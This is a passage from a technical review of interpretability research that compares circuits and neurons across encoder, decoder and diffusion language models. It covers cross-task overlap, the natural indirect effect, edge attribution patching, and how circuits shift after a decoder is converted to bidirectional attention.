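The overlaps hardly separate the two types of task. Cross-task faithfulness separates them better, and grouping tasks by it placed all five formal tasks together, apart from the functional ones. The separation was clearer when Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with individual neurons. However, the median cross-task faithfulness between formal tasks was 0.11, meaning that a circuit for one typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another, so there doesn't seem to be a single grammar circuit that handles all of them.

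The overlap came largely from feed-forward blocks, all of which appeared in every circuit. The common connections ran through the whole depth of the model, so the overlap was not just a shared stage for reading the text. The English sentences in the functional tasks were not the only cause either, because a circuit for sums such as "25 + 3 =" had about the same small overlap with the formal tasks. That circuit also had no especially large overlap with the circuit for choosing a later year.

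Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a much clearer separation. They studied six decoders with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, divided into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They chose these domains because different brain networks support them in people, although they note that neuroscientists have not tested many of the individual tasks in brain scans.

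For each task, they wrote pairs of problems with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". They estimated a feed-forward neuron's importance by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two problems by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to that activation. They then took the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task and, while the model worked on a problem from another task, replaced their activations with those from the paired problem.

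| Domain of the selected neurons | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The drop in other domains serves as a control because the intervention replaces the same number of neurons in both cases. The specialisation looks strong, particularly for language.

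The choice of tasks may explain the different results. Han and colleagues include several closely related tasks in each domain. Their formal reasoning tasks include adding two numbers written in digits, two written in words, and three written in digits. Seven of their nine physical tasks share a template with two solved examples. Hanna and colleagues mostly chose tasks with less in common. When they compared two nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, the circuits had an overlap of 0.43, far above the median.

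Han and colleagues also examined only feed-forward neurons at the last position, immediately before the answer. Two arithmetic tasks might share neurons there because both answers are numbers, even if the model calculates them differently. Han and colleagues report that similar wording in the prompts does not fully explain the overlap, but similar answers might still contribute to it. Their comparison with GPT-2, which had a division only between language and everything else, doesn't rule this out. GPT-2 couldn't do the reasoning tasks, so it may have had no neurons that reliably picked the right number.

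The GPT-2 result also suggests a problem with comparing architectures. If specialisation appears only once a model can do the tasks, a small encoder will look less specialised than a large decoder even if the attention mask has no effect. Researchers would need to compare models with similar accuracy, as Jiang did when comparing probes.

### The natural indirect effect

Mueller and colleagues measured how individual neurons contribute to subject-verb agreement. They took their method from Finlayson and colleagues, who had used it in 2021 to study how GPT-2 and two other models that predict text in sequence process English sentences.

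For the prompt "The doctor near the cars ___ it", the correct verb form might be "observes" and the incorrect one "observe". The measure starts with the ratio of the two probabilities,

$$y=\frac{p(\text{observe}\mid\text{doctor})}{p(\text{observes}\mid\text{doctor})}$$

which is below 1 if the model prefers the correct form. The experimenter then runs the model on the same sentence with "doctors" instead of "doctor" and records the activation of one neuron. Finally, the experimenter puts that value into the original run and recalculates the ratio, which can be written $y_z$. The natural indirect effect of the neuron is

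$$\text{NIE}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_z-y}{y}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_z}{y}-1\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and verbs. "Indirect" refers to the fact that the change in the subject reaches the output only through that neuron. "Natural" means that the inserted value comes from a real sentence, unlike an arbitrary value such as zero.

Suppose the model gives "observes" a probability of 0.08 and "observe" 0.02, so $y=0.25$. With the neuron's value from the plural sentence, the probabilities become 0.06 and 0.03, so $y_z=0.5$. The effect is $0.5/0.25-1=1$, which means that changing the neuron's value doubled the odds of the plural verb. An effect of zero would mean that the change left the odds the same, and a negative effect that it lowered them.

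The total effect uses the same formula, but the subject changes in the prompt itself. If the model's probabilities after "doctors" are 0.09 for "observe" and 0.01 for "observes", the ratio is 9 and the total effect is $9/0.25-1=35$.

These effects depend heavily on how confident a model is. If a model always gives the right form $k$ times the probability of the wrong one, the total effect is $k^2-1$, which is 15 when $k=4$ and 99 when $k=10$, even though both models get every sentence right. Mueller and colleagues found total effects that were often a couple of orders of magnitude smaller in masked models than in decoders, so we could learn little about mechanisms by comparing the raw sizes. Taking the logarithm of the ratio would reduce the problem but not remove it, since the total effects in this example would still be 2.8 and 4.6. It is safer to compare where the effects occur and which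 neurons have the largest ones.

### Agreement neurons in multilingual BERT and XGLM

Mueller and colleagues compared multilingual BERT, an encoder, with XGLM, a multilingual decoder. They also tested five monolingual encoders. The test sentences were in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish, with up to 200 for each grammatical structure. In some sentences the verb directly follows the subject, as in "The athlete investigates". In others a phrase or clause separates them, as in "The manager behind the bikes observes" or "The farmers that the parent loves confuse".

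Mueller and colleagues plotted the largest effects in each layer and found one pattern when the subject and verb were adjacent and another when they were separated. Both patterns appeared in the encoders and in XGLM, and Finlayson and colleagues had already found them in English decoders. This is evidence against one possible interaction between architecture and task, in which only encoders or only decoders would treat the two structures differently. Mueller and colleagues leave open whether each model has two agreement mechanisms or uses one mechanism in two ways.

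The similarity fits the theoretical prediction for this kind of task. The subject always comes before the verb, so a decoder already has the information it needs. In the example ending in "it", the encoder also receives that final word, but the word doesn't indicate whether the verb should be singular or plural.

Mueller and colleagues then took the 30 neurons with the largest effects for each structure. Within English, different agreement structures shared many of these neurons in both models. Almost none of the neurons had large effects on common word pairs such as "police officer" or plausible descriptions such as "red apple". This control suggests that the neurons do more than track which words often go together.

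Mueller and colleagues found that agreement neurons in XGLM overlapped significantly between languages for every pair of structures, but most overlaps in multilingual BERT were not significant. The significant ones involved sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb. Even in XGLM, most agreement neurons were specific to one language. But the neurons that XGLM shared between languages seemed fairly general, because the same structure in two languages had no more neurons in common than two different structures did.

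Part of the difference in significance may come from the number of neurons in each model. Multilingual BERT has 9,984 in this analysis and XGLM has 25,600. Two random sets of 30 have an 8.6% chance of sharing at least one neuron in multilingual BERT, but only about a 3.5% chance in XGLM. At the usual 5% threshold, a single shared neuron would be significant in XGLM but not in multilingual BERT. This matters because Mueller and colleagues describe the overlap between languages as very low. Testing the difference between the two models directly would be more informative than comparing their separate significance results.

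The "neurons" here also appear to be entries in the residual stream rather than feed-forward neurons. The totals equal 13 vectors of 768 entries and 25 vectors of 1,024, which would be one vector after each layer plus the token embeddings. A difference in how many entries matter could therefore reflect format rather than computation, as in the rotation example.

This affects another result, about how widely each model distributes its agreement information. Mueller and colleagues started by changing the most important neurons together, then added more until they had changed all of them, and noted where the effect was largest. The percentages below are for sentences in which the verb directly follows the subject.

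| Language | Single-language encoder | Multilingual BERT | XGLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.8% | 8.7% | 16.5% |
| French | 10.6% | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| German | 8.7% | 6.7% | 18.0% |
| Dutch | 5.8% | 2.9% | 37.5% |

The encoders usually needed a smaller share of neurons than the decoders, and GPT-2 needed 25.0% in English. In French, however, multilingual BERT needed a larger share than XGLM, and ten times the share it needed in Dutch. The gap between the architectures varies by language, but with only one multilingual model of each type, it is unclear whether this is due to the architecture or to particular features of the two models.

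In multilingual BERT, changing the most effective set of neurons produced an effect of about 340 for simple agreement, but changing all the neurons produced an effect close to zero. Many neurons have weak effects in the opposite direction, which cancel out the rest. Mueller and colleagues infer that accuracy tests can underestimate how much grammatical information an encoder contains. If so, a low score is poor evidence that the encoder lacks the relevant components.

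The comparison is confounded because the models differ in size, training data and training objective. XGLM has a reported 564 million parameters and 24 layers, while multilingual BERT has a reported 110 million and 12. Size could affect the result in either direction. A small multilingual model might have to share neurons between languages because it has less room for each, which would make the result for multilingual BERT more surprising. But a larger model might be better at finding what languages have in common.

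Within one decoder, the overlap in agreement units can also vary greatly between language pairs. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that the units for agreement in Gemma 3 4B overlapped by about 10% between English and Russian but only 2% between English and Chinese. For subject-verb agreement, the overlap among all pairs of 90 languages ranged from zero to 72% and tended to be higher for languages with similar grammar. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Mueller and colleagues, who used a different method.

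The matched Ettin pairs could provide a cleaner test of the layer patterns and the spread of agreement information. Tracing factual recall in these pairs could also show whether the encoders' low trivia scores come from missing facts or from trouble retrieving them.

### Number comparison in six decoders

Circuits can differ between models even when the architecture and accuracy are nearly the same. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, gave questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" to four Qwen models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. All six are decoders, and each got at least 98% of the answers right.

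They paired each question with a version in which the numbers had swapped places, so that the correct answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the "Yes" run into the "No" run. If $z$ is the model's score for an answer, the effect of a head is

$$\Delta z=\frac{z_{\text{patched}}-z_{\text{No run}}}{z_{\text{Yes run}}-z_{\text{No run}}}$$

A value of 0 means the head changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the result of the "Yes" run. The table shows the three largest effects in each model. Layer numbers start at zero.

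| Model | Layer of strongest head | Strongest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 of 28 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 of 36 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 of 36 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 28 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 of 32 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25 of 42 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models rely on one or two heads, while Llama and Gemma distribute the computation more widely. The figures support this for Gemma, where no head has a large effect, but not for Llama. Llama's strongest head has more than twice the effect of its second strongest, so it stands out more clearly than the strongest head in Qwen2.5-7B.

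They also looked for the layer where the answer first becomes visible, by projecting each layer's activations onto the two directions with the most variation and checking whether the "Yes" and "No" questions formed separate groups. In the Qwen models, the groups appeared only after the layer with the strongest head. In Llama, they were already visible at layer 13, before the strongest head at layer 15. In Gemma, they began to separate around layer 18, well before the strongest head at layer 25. This suggests that the strongest heads in Llama and Gemma pass on an answer that earlier components produced.

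Two directions are few in a space with thousands of dimensions, though, so the answer could already be present in an earlier layer of a Qwen model, in a direction with less variation. A linear probe could check for this. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding a multiple of the main direction to the output of the strongest head often reversed the answer. That head can therefore influence the decision, but this doesn't show that it is the first component to compare the numbers.

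Whatever explains the differences between the six decoders, it can't be the attention mask, which is the same in all of them.

### Chance levels and repeated training runs

An overlap between two sets of components is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap expected by chance. If two circuits each contain a random 2% of a model's connections, they will share about 0.04% of the connections, and about 3.96% will belong to at least one circuit. Their expected overlap is the ratio of these, about 0.01. The median overlap of 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found is about ten times as large, though small in absolute terms. For the 0.1% of neurons that Han and colleagues selected, the expected overlap is about 0.0005. The average overlap they found between different domains was 0.03, about 60 times as large.

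Differences in circuit size also limit the maximum possible overlap. In the study by Hanna and colleagues, the average circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of connections, and the one for coloured objects 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only 0.71/3.00, or 0.24. If circuits in encoders differed less in size than those in decoders, encoders could show higher overlaps without sharing a greater proportion of each circuit.

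Random selection is also too easy a baseline in some cases. A working circuit has to connect the input to the output, and some components, such as the feed-forward blocks that appeared in every circuit, may be important for almost any task. Mueller and colleagues used a more realistic control for the overlap they found between structures. They repeated the analysis on a multilingual BERT with random weights and found almost no overlap, so the network's layout alone doesn't produce the overlap in the trained model. But a network with random weights hasn't learned agreement, so this control can't show how much two trained networks would differ by chance.

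To separate the effect of architecture from chance variation in training, researchers need at least two training runs of the same model, with the same data but different random starting weights. Suppose a decoder shares 20% of its agreement neurons between two languages and an encoder shares 5%. If retraining the decoder with a new random seed gives 8%, two copies of the same decoder differ by 12 points, and the 15-point gap between the encoder and the first decoder is weak evidence of an architectural difference. Several runs of each model would show how the gap between architectures compares with the variation within each. That variation can matter, as it did for the recurrent networks that learned the same odd-or-even task with circuits of different sizes.

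The order of the feed-forward neurons in a layer is arbitrary, since rearranging them along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged, so researchers can't compare two runs by checking whether neuron 17 does the same thing in both. It is better to measure how much each pair of tasks overlaps within one model and check whether other models have the same pattern. Han and colleagues did this for six decoders by ranking pairs of tasks by overlap and comparing the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. The average $\tau$ between decoders was 0.70, which means that two decoders agreed on about 85% of comparisons on average, ignoring ties. When the rankings were based on how much intervening on one task's neurons damaged another task, the average was 0.59, or about 80% agreement.

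These figures give a provisional baseline for encoders. If an encoder's ranking agreed with the decoders' rankings at about 0.70, its organisation of tasks would be no more unusual than another decoder's. A much lower value would suggest a real difference, provided the encoder did the tasks about as well as the decoders. The six decoders differ in size, training data and model family, so two runs of one model would probably agree more closely. That closer agreement would be the right baseline for comparing a matched encoder and decoder.

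## Circuits before and after a decoder is converted to bidirectional attention

Researchers can't match circuits connection by connection between two separately trained models, but they can if one model started as a copy of the other. Converting a decoder into a masked diffusion model creates such a pair. The conversion involves removing the causal mask and training the model further on masked text. Kong and colleagues traced circuits for four tasks before and after two such conversions. This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing whether switching to bidirectional attention changes the circuits for some kinds of task more than others.

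### What the conversion holds fixed

One pair is the decoder Qwen2.5-7B and the diffusion model Dream-Base-7B, and the other is the decoder LLaMA-2-7B and the diffusion model DiffuLLaMA-7B. In each pair, the diffusion model has the same size and layout as the decoder, and its training started from the decoder's finished weights. Differences between the two therefore can't come from size, layout or different random starting weights.

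Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give the training objective for masked diffusion. For each text, the training procedure picks a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability $t$. In the notation used earlier for BERT, training then minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i\mid\tilde{x})\right]$$

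The factor $1/t$ stops heavily masked texts from dominating. In a 20-token text, a masking rate $t$ of 0.15 masks about 3 tokens with a weight of 6.7 each, and a rate of 0.9 masks about 18 with a weight of 1.1 each. The weights add up to about 20 in both cases.

Dream is in some ways an encoder, because it has a bidirectional mask and an objective close to BERT's. But it acquired much of its knowledge as a decoder, and it still predicts each masked token from the position before it, as a decoder does. In the Ettin suite, converted decoders did not match models trained as encoders from the start at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

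Some evidence suggests that Dream still resembles Qwen internally. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each layer changes the direction of the residual stream, using the cosine similarity between the stream before and after the layer. In LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, layers 1 to 13 changed it very little, with similarities above 0.95. Dream had no such run of layers, and its similarities closely followed Qwen's throughout. Dream's circuits are therefore better evidence about how a decoder adapts to bidirectional attention than about how encoders work.

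### Four tasks and the problems both models solve

Kong and colleagues use the entropy gap, which measures how much later text helps predict a token, to sort their tasks. The answer lengths in this table are for the Qwen pair, and those for the LLaMA pair are in brackets where they differ.

| Task | Group | Example | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | causal | "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to", answer "Mary" | 1 |
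| Greater-than | causal | a film came out in 1975 and became popular in a later year, answer "1976" | 2 |
| Semantic infilling | global | the chef chopped "fresh vegetables" and added them to the soup, with the quoted phrase hidden | 3 (4) |
| Countdown | global | make 24 from 4, 6 and 8, answer "6 * (8 - 4)" | 12 (13) |

The tests used 700 problems for each causal task, 1,000 for semantic infilling and 2,500 for Countdown. The circuit analysis used 500 problems per task that both models in a pair had solved. This is a sensible control, because circuits for right and wrong answers could differ for uninteresting reasons. But it limits the Countdown analysis to 20% of the problems, all of which Qwen could already solve from left to right. The analysis would therefore miss any new method that Dream uses only on problems Qwen can't solve.

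### How edge attribution patching works

The connections in these circuits are called edges. An edge runs from one component to a later one, for example from the feed-forward block in layer 5 to the query of a head in layer 9. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them, according to Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Patching them one at a time would take a separate run of the model for each edge and prompt. Edge attribution patching instead estimates the effects of all the edges together:

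1. Run the model on a corrupted prompt and record the output $z'_u$ of every component $u$.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the outputs $z_u$.
3. Compute the gradient $\nabla_v L$ for every component $v$, which is how fast the loss $L$ would change if the input to $v$ changed slightly.
4. Give the edge from $u$ to $v$ the score $(z'_u-z_u)^\top\nabla_v L$.

The score can be badly wrong when the loss is flat near the clean prompt. Suppose an edge carries the value 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one. The loss is 0 for values up to 3, then rises by 1 per unit. Patching the edge would raise the loss by 2, but the gradient at the clean value is zero, so the score is zero.

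To fix this, the paper averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. The paper blends the prompts' token embeddings, but a simpler example blends the edge's own value. Five equal steps from the corrupted value to the clean one give 4.4, 3.8, 3.2, 2.6 and 2, where the gradients are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average gradient is 0.6, so the score is $3\times0.6=1.8$, close to the true score of 2.

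In tests on GPT-2 small, this version found circuits at least as faithful as the simpler one did. On indirect object identification, however, its circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when Hanna and colleagues measured performance by the difference between the two names' scores, whereas circuits based on actual patching soon passed 0.8.

Kong and colleagues use the improved version. For Countdown, they corrupt a problem by raising the target by one and shuffling the numbers, and they keep only solvable problems with answers of the same length. In a diffusion model, the clean and corrupted prompts have masks in the same positions, so the masks aren't part of the corruption. They average the scores over the steps in which the model fills in its answer.

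### Overlap and mean depth

For each model and task, Kong and colleagues keep the 1,000 edges with the largest absolute scores. If two of these sets share $s$ edges, their overlap (shared edges divided by edges in either set) is

$$J=\frac{s}{2000-s},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{2000J}{1+J}$$

An overlap of 0.193 therefore means about 324 shared edges, and 0.008 means about 16. They also compute the average layer of the important components,

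$$\text{mean depth}=\frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$$

where $A_l$ is the total attribution score in layer $l$. They call this the centre of gravity. Qwen and Dream have 28 layers and the LLaMA pair has 32, numbered from zero. The brackets give the range of overlaps for sets of 50 to 1,000 edges.

| Pair and task | Overlap | Shared edges out of 1,000 | Mean depth, decoder | Mean depth, diffusion model |
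|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen/Dream, indirect object | 0.193 (0.193–0.227) | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Qwen/Dream, greater-than | 0.290 (0.290–0.428) | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Qwen/Dream, semantic infilling | 0.225 (0.176–0.288) | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Qwen/Dream, Countdown | 0.008 (0.008–0.041) | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA, indirect object | 0.088 (0.088–0.123) | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA, greater-than | 0.054 (0.010–0.054) | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
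| LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA, semantic infilling | 0.018 (0.010–0.018) | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |
| LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA, Countdown | 0.032 (0.010–0.032) | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves more of the decoder's circuits on causal tasks and reorganises them more on global ones, moving them to much earlier layers. This broadly fits the theoretical prediction that the attention mask should matter most where later text is useful. The depth figures support the conclusion quite well. In both pairs, the important components move 9 to 12 layers earlier for the global tasks, 4 to 6 layers earlier for greater-than, and 2 or 3 layers later for indirect object identification.

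### What the overlap figures can support

The overlaps are less convincing. In the Qwen pair, semantic infilling, a global task, has a higher overlap than indirect object identification, a causal one. Only Countdown's overlap differs clearly from the others. In the LLaMA pair, the causal tasks do have higher overlaps than the global ones, but even the best-preserved task shares fewer edges than semantic infilling does in the Qwen pair.

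Even the circuit for indirect object identification is only partly preserved. About two thirds of Dream's strongest edges for this task are not among Qwen's strongest, which gives an overlap of 0.193. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues often found overlaps of 0.05 to 0.15 between circuits for different tasks. The networks and circuits differ in size, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that 0.193 is modest for a single task. An overlap of 0.008 is still more than chance. Qwen has about 936,000 edges when counted in the same way as GPT-2's, so two random sets of 1,000 would share only about one.

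One thousand edges are only about 0.1% of that total. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that used 1–2% of a model's edges and recovered at least 85% of its performance. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their sets are not complete circuits. They made the sets the same size so that size differences wouldn't affect the overlap.

The overlap also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. When Kong and colleagues repeated indirect object identification with a harder corruption, which uses the other name in the sentence, the overlap rose to 0.390, or 561 shared edges. The diffusion model's mean depth was still about 3 layers greater than the decoder's, so depth seems to be the more stable measure.

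Kong and colleagues also list 30 top edges for each model on indirect object identification and Countdown. The number of listed edges the two models share is rather surprising.

| Pair | Indirect object | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen/Dream | 3 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 20 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

In the Qwen pair, this reverses the main result. The lists are also hard to reconcile with the reported overlaps. If Qwen and Dream share 12 of their top 30 edges on Countdown, they share at least 12 of their top 50, an overlap of at least $12/88\approx0.14$, but the highest overlap reported for any set size is 0.041. The lists may use a different ranking or come from a different run. The figure of 16 shared edges needs some caution until someone explains the discrepancy.

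Even accurately measured overlap wouldn't establish whether the models share a mechanism. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other", answer "gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country had 58% of their components in common. The category circuit recovered 61% of the model's performance on the country task, but the country circuit recovered only 20% on the category task. An equivalent test here would run Dream with only Qwen's circuit intact and measure how much of Dream's performance remains.

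### What the depth figures can support

Of the 30 edges listed for Dream, 14 lie in layers 0 and 1, and 16 start in layer 21 or later, so a mean depth of 4.8 doesn't imply that Dream solves Countdown in layer 5. Qwen's list has 2 edges in layer 0 and 28 that start in layer 20 or later. If the lists are representative of the strongest edges, Dream has added a lot of computation in the early layers while keeping much of the circuitry in the late layers.

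Answer length explains the order of the tasks just as well as the distinction between causal and global tasks does. In both pairs, the longer the answer, the further the important components move towards the early layers. Two rankings of only four tasks would match perfectly by chance one time in 24, but there is also a plausible reason for this match. A decoder writes a Countdown expression one token at a time, with the earlier tokens already in place. A diffusion model starts with 12 mask tokens that differ only in position, so it has to bring in all other information through attention, which may shift more of the computation to the first layers. Ten of Dream's 14 early edges run from the input to the attention heads of layer 0, which fits this explanation.

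Kong and colleagues tested whether the number of denoising steps could explain the change in depth. They varied the number of steps on greater-than and semantic infilling with Qwen and Dream, but this does not vary the length of the answer.

| Task | Steps | Mean depth, Qwen | Mean depth, Dream | Layers earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2 | 18.65 | 14.36 | 4.29 |
| Greater-than | 4 | 18.65 | 14.86 | 3.79 |
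| Greater-than | 8 | 18.65 | 14.81 | 3.84 |
| Semantic infilling | 2 | 13.68 | 10.57 | 3.12 |
| Semantic infilling | 4 | 13.68 | 10.65 | 3.03 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that extra steps alone don't cause the shift, since more steps don't make it larger. However, the semantic-infilling results conflict with the main ones. With 3 steps, Dream's mean depth was 3.8, almost 10 layers earlier than Qwen's. With 2 or 4 steps, it was about 10.6, only 3 layers earlier. They don't explain why 3 steps would give such a different result from both 2 and 4, and the reason isn't obvious. If the smaller shift is right, semantic infilling shifts less than greater-than does, and Countdown is the only task in the Qwen pair with a large shift.

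### Ablations

Edge scores are estimates, so Kong and colleagues also disabled some of the components and edges directly. On indirect object identification, disabling the edges that both models share reduced accuracy to 28.1%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen unshared edges left it at 92.4%, give or take 1.2 points across five random choices. This is good evidence that the shared edges are important, but weaker evidence that they are important because they are shared. Edges that rank highly in both models probably have higher scores than most, so a fairer control would use unshared edges with similar scores.

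Setting selected attention heads and feed-forward values in layers 2 to 8 of a diffusion model to zero reduced its accuracy on Countdown from 91.2% to 35.2%. Accuracy was 89.4% when an equal number of random values or components from layers 16 to 24 were set to zero instead.

The diffusion model therefore needs some of its early components to solve these problems. But the test doesn't include the original decoder, which may depend on its early layers just as much, so it can't show that the conversion made them more important. Hanna and colleagues also point out that setting a component's values to zero can break a network even when that component is unimportant. The starting accuracy is puzzling too, since the problems were chosen because both models solve them, and it should therefore be 100%. Kong and colleagues conclude only that these components contribute to Countdown under this particular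 test.

### Specialised components

Kong and colleagues also argue that conversion makes individual components less specialised. They multiply a component's output by the model's output matrix, a technique called the logit lens, to see which tokens it favours. They then measure the gap between the two highest token scores. On the greater-than task, the average gap across the top 100 components was 3.11 in Qwen and 0.09 in Dream.

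In the LLaMA pair, however, the gap was 0.11 before conversion and 0.04 after. Qwen is the exception, since LLaMA is also an ordinary decoder but its gap is much closer to those of the two diffusion models. The gap also grows with the size of a component's output. The average top score of the feed-forward block in layer 26 was 198 in Qwen and 7.6 in Dream, so the gap should be smaller in Dream even if the block favours the same tokens.

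Entropy over the ten highest-scoring tokens differs much less between the models. On greater-than, it was 2.17 in Qwen and between 2.26 and 2.29 in the other three. The maximum for ten tokens is $\ln 10\approx2.30$, so by this measure the average component in all four models hardly distinguishes between its top ten tokens.

The evidence is better for indirect object identification, where Kong and colleagues compared how strongly components favoured names over other tokens. The median advantage for names was 0.90 in Qwen and 0.89 in LLaMA, compared with 0.31 in Dream and 0.05 in DiffuLLaMA. This suggests that the conversion can change what components do even when a task's circuit stays at a similar depth.

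### Other comparisons of decoders and diffusion models

Park and Jo looked for the place where models recall facts such as which team Lionel Messi plays for. They compared Qwen with Dream and LLaMA-3-8B with LLaDA, using a method called causal tracing. They first added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer. Then they restored the original activations at one position and a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

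$$100\times\frac{P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In all four models, restoring the feed-forward output at the last token of the subject had a strong effect in the early-to-middle layers. In a decoder, this is the first position that can attend to the whole name. A bidirectional model could collect the same information at an earlier token such as "Lionel", but LLaDA also relies on the last token. LLaDA never had a causal mask, so weights inherited from a decoder can't explain this.

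The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even when Park and Jo compared facts that both models predicted with similar confidence. They take this to mean that recall happens in the same place but is more widely distributed. The text before the answer is enough for recalling a fact, so these results agree with those of Kong and colleagues on causal tasks. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Yohan Jo co-wrote both.

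Park and Jo also found that models using the same location can behave differently. They edited the weights there to change facts, such as making Inter Miami Messi's club. Edits with one-token answers worked in both kinds of model, but longer answers failed much more often in the diffusion models. The edit had been fitted with every answer token masked, whereas a diffusion model fills in its answer in stages and works from partly completed versions. Including partly completed answers in the fitting restored most of the performance. The way a model generates text can therefore affect an experiment's result.

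The layer-skipping results from Goel and colleagues fit less well with a general move to early layers. The researchers skipped layers that barely changed the direction of the residual stream and measured the remaining accuracy on GSM8k, a set of math word problems.

| Layers skipped | LLaDA | Dream-Base | Dream-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 101% | 91% | 82% |
| 4 | 94% | 68% | 18% | 42% |
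| 6 | 94% | 22% | 4% | 6% |

The skipped layers in LLaDA were mostly in the first 40–60% of the network. If bidirectional training generally moves computation into the early layers, skipping some of them should harm a model trained only bidirectionally. But the experiment never skips two neighbouring layers, so the remaining early layers may compensate for the skipped ones. Math word problems also might not use the same components as Countdown.

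Goel and colleagues attribute LLaDA's tolerance of skipped layers to its diffusion objective, but LLaDA also differs from Qwen in size, layout and training data. The results for Dream don't settle whether the objective is responsible, because with four layers skipped, the base version does better than Qwen and the instruction-tuned version does worse.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, found a different peculiarity in the early layers. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features, and replaced the model's own activations with the approximations. This usually made predictions worse in Qwen, a decoder, as expected when information is lost, but sometimes improved them in the early layers of the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA. Early activations therefore seem to differ between decoders and diffusion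 models, but the result doesn't show that diffusion models do more of their computation there. If anything, the original activations in those layers may contain something that makes predictions worse.

The 2026 studies agree that Dream keeps much of Qwen's organisation. None of the other three studies traces the same task in both models to test the claim about global tasks.

### What a control decoder would show

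In the first version of their paper, Kong and colleagues said that comparing a decoder with its converted copy isolates the effect of the training objective. They withdrew this claim in the latest version, acknowledging that the objective, the way the model generates its answer, the additional training data and the course of training all change together. They also present their explanation, that models keep old circuits where these still suit the task, only as a working hypothesis.

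A control decoder would help to separate these causes. It would be Qwen2.5-7B trained on the same additional data as Dream, for just as long, but with a causal mask and next-token prediction. If its mean depth on Countdown moved from 16.5 to 14.0, further training would account for 2.5 of the 11.7 layers by which Dream moved, and the other 9.2 would need another explanation. The control would be even more useful for interpreting overlap. Dream shares 16 of its strongest 1,000 edges with Qwen on Countdown, which would be remarkable if the control still shared 500, but if the control shared only 30, the Countdown circuit would be unstable under further training of either kind.

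Existing research gives some reason to expect circuits to remain stable after conversion. Kong and colleagues cite *Fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms* (2024) and *LLM circuit analyses are consistent across training and scale* (2024), among others, as evidence that similar circuits recur across models and scales. But two models can use a similar algorithm with different edges, so this evidence doesn't show how many of the top 1,000 edges would remain. Wang and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a base diffusion model still work after instruction tuning, so the model's features seem fairly stable under further training. However, the instruction tuning came after the switch to diffusion, and features are not the same as edges.

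The control decoder would not separate the effect of the attention mask from that of the objective. To separate them, one could train another copy of Qwen to fill in masked tokens under a causal mask. Comparing this copy with Dream would show the effect of the mask, and comparing it with the control decoder would show the effect of the objective, provided all three were trained on the same data. Each comparison should also include several training runs and tasks with equally long answers. For example, one could compare Countdown with copying a 12-token expression from earlier in the prompt.

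Training small models from scratch would be an alternative that takes less compute. Vicentino has released checkpoints of a decoder and a diffusion model trained on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories. His comparison covers training speed and the variety of the stories, not circuits. The decoder began to overfit by step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving at step 20,000, so anyone tracing circuits in these models should match them by task performance rather than by training step.
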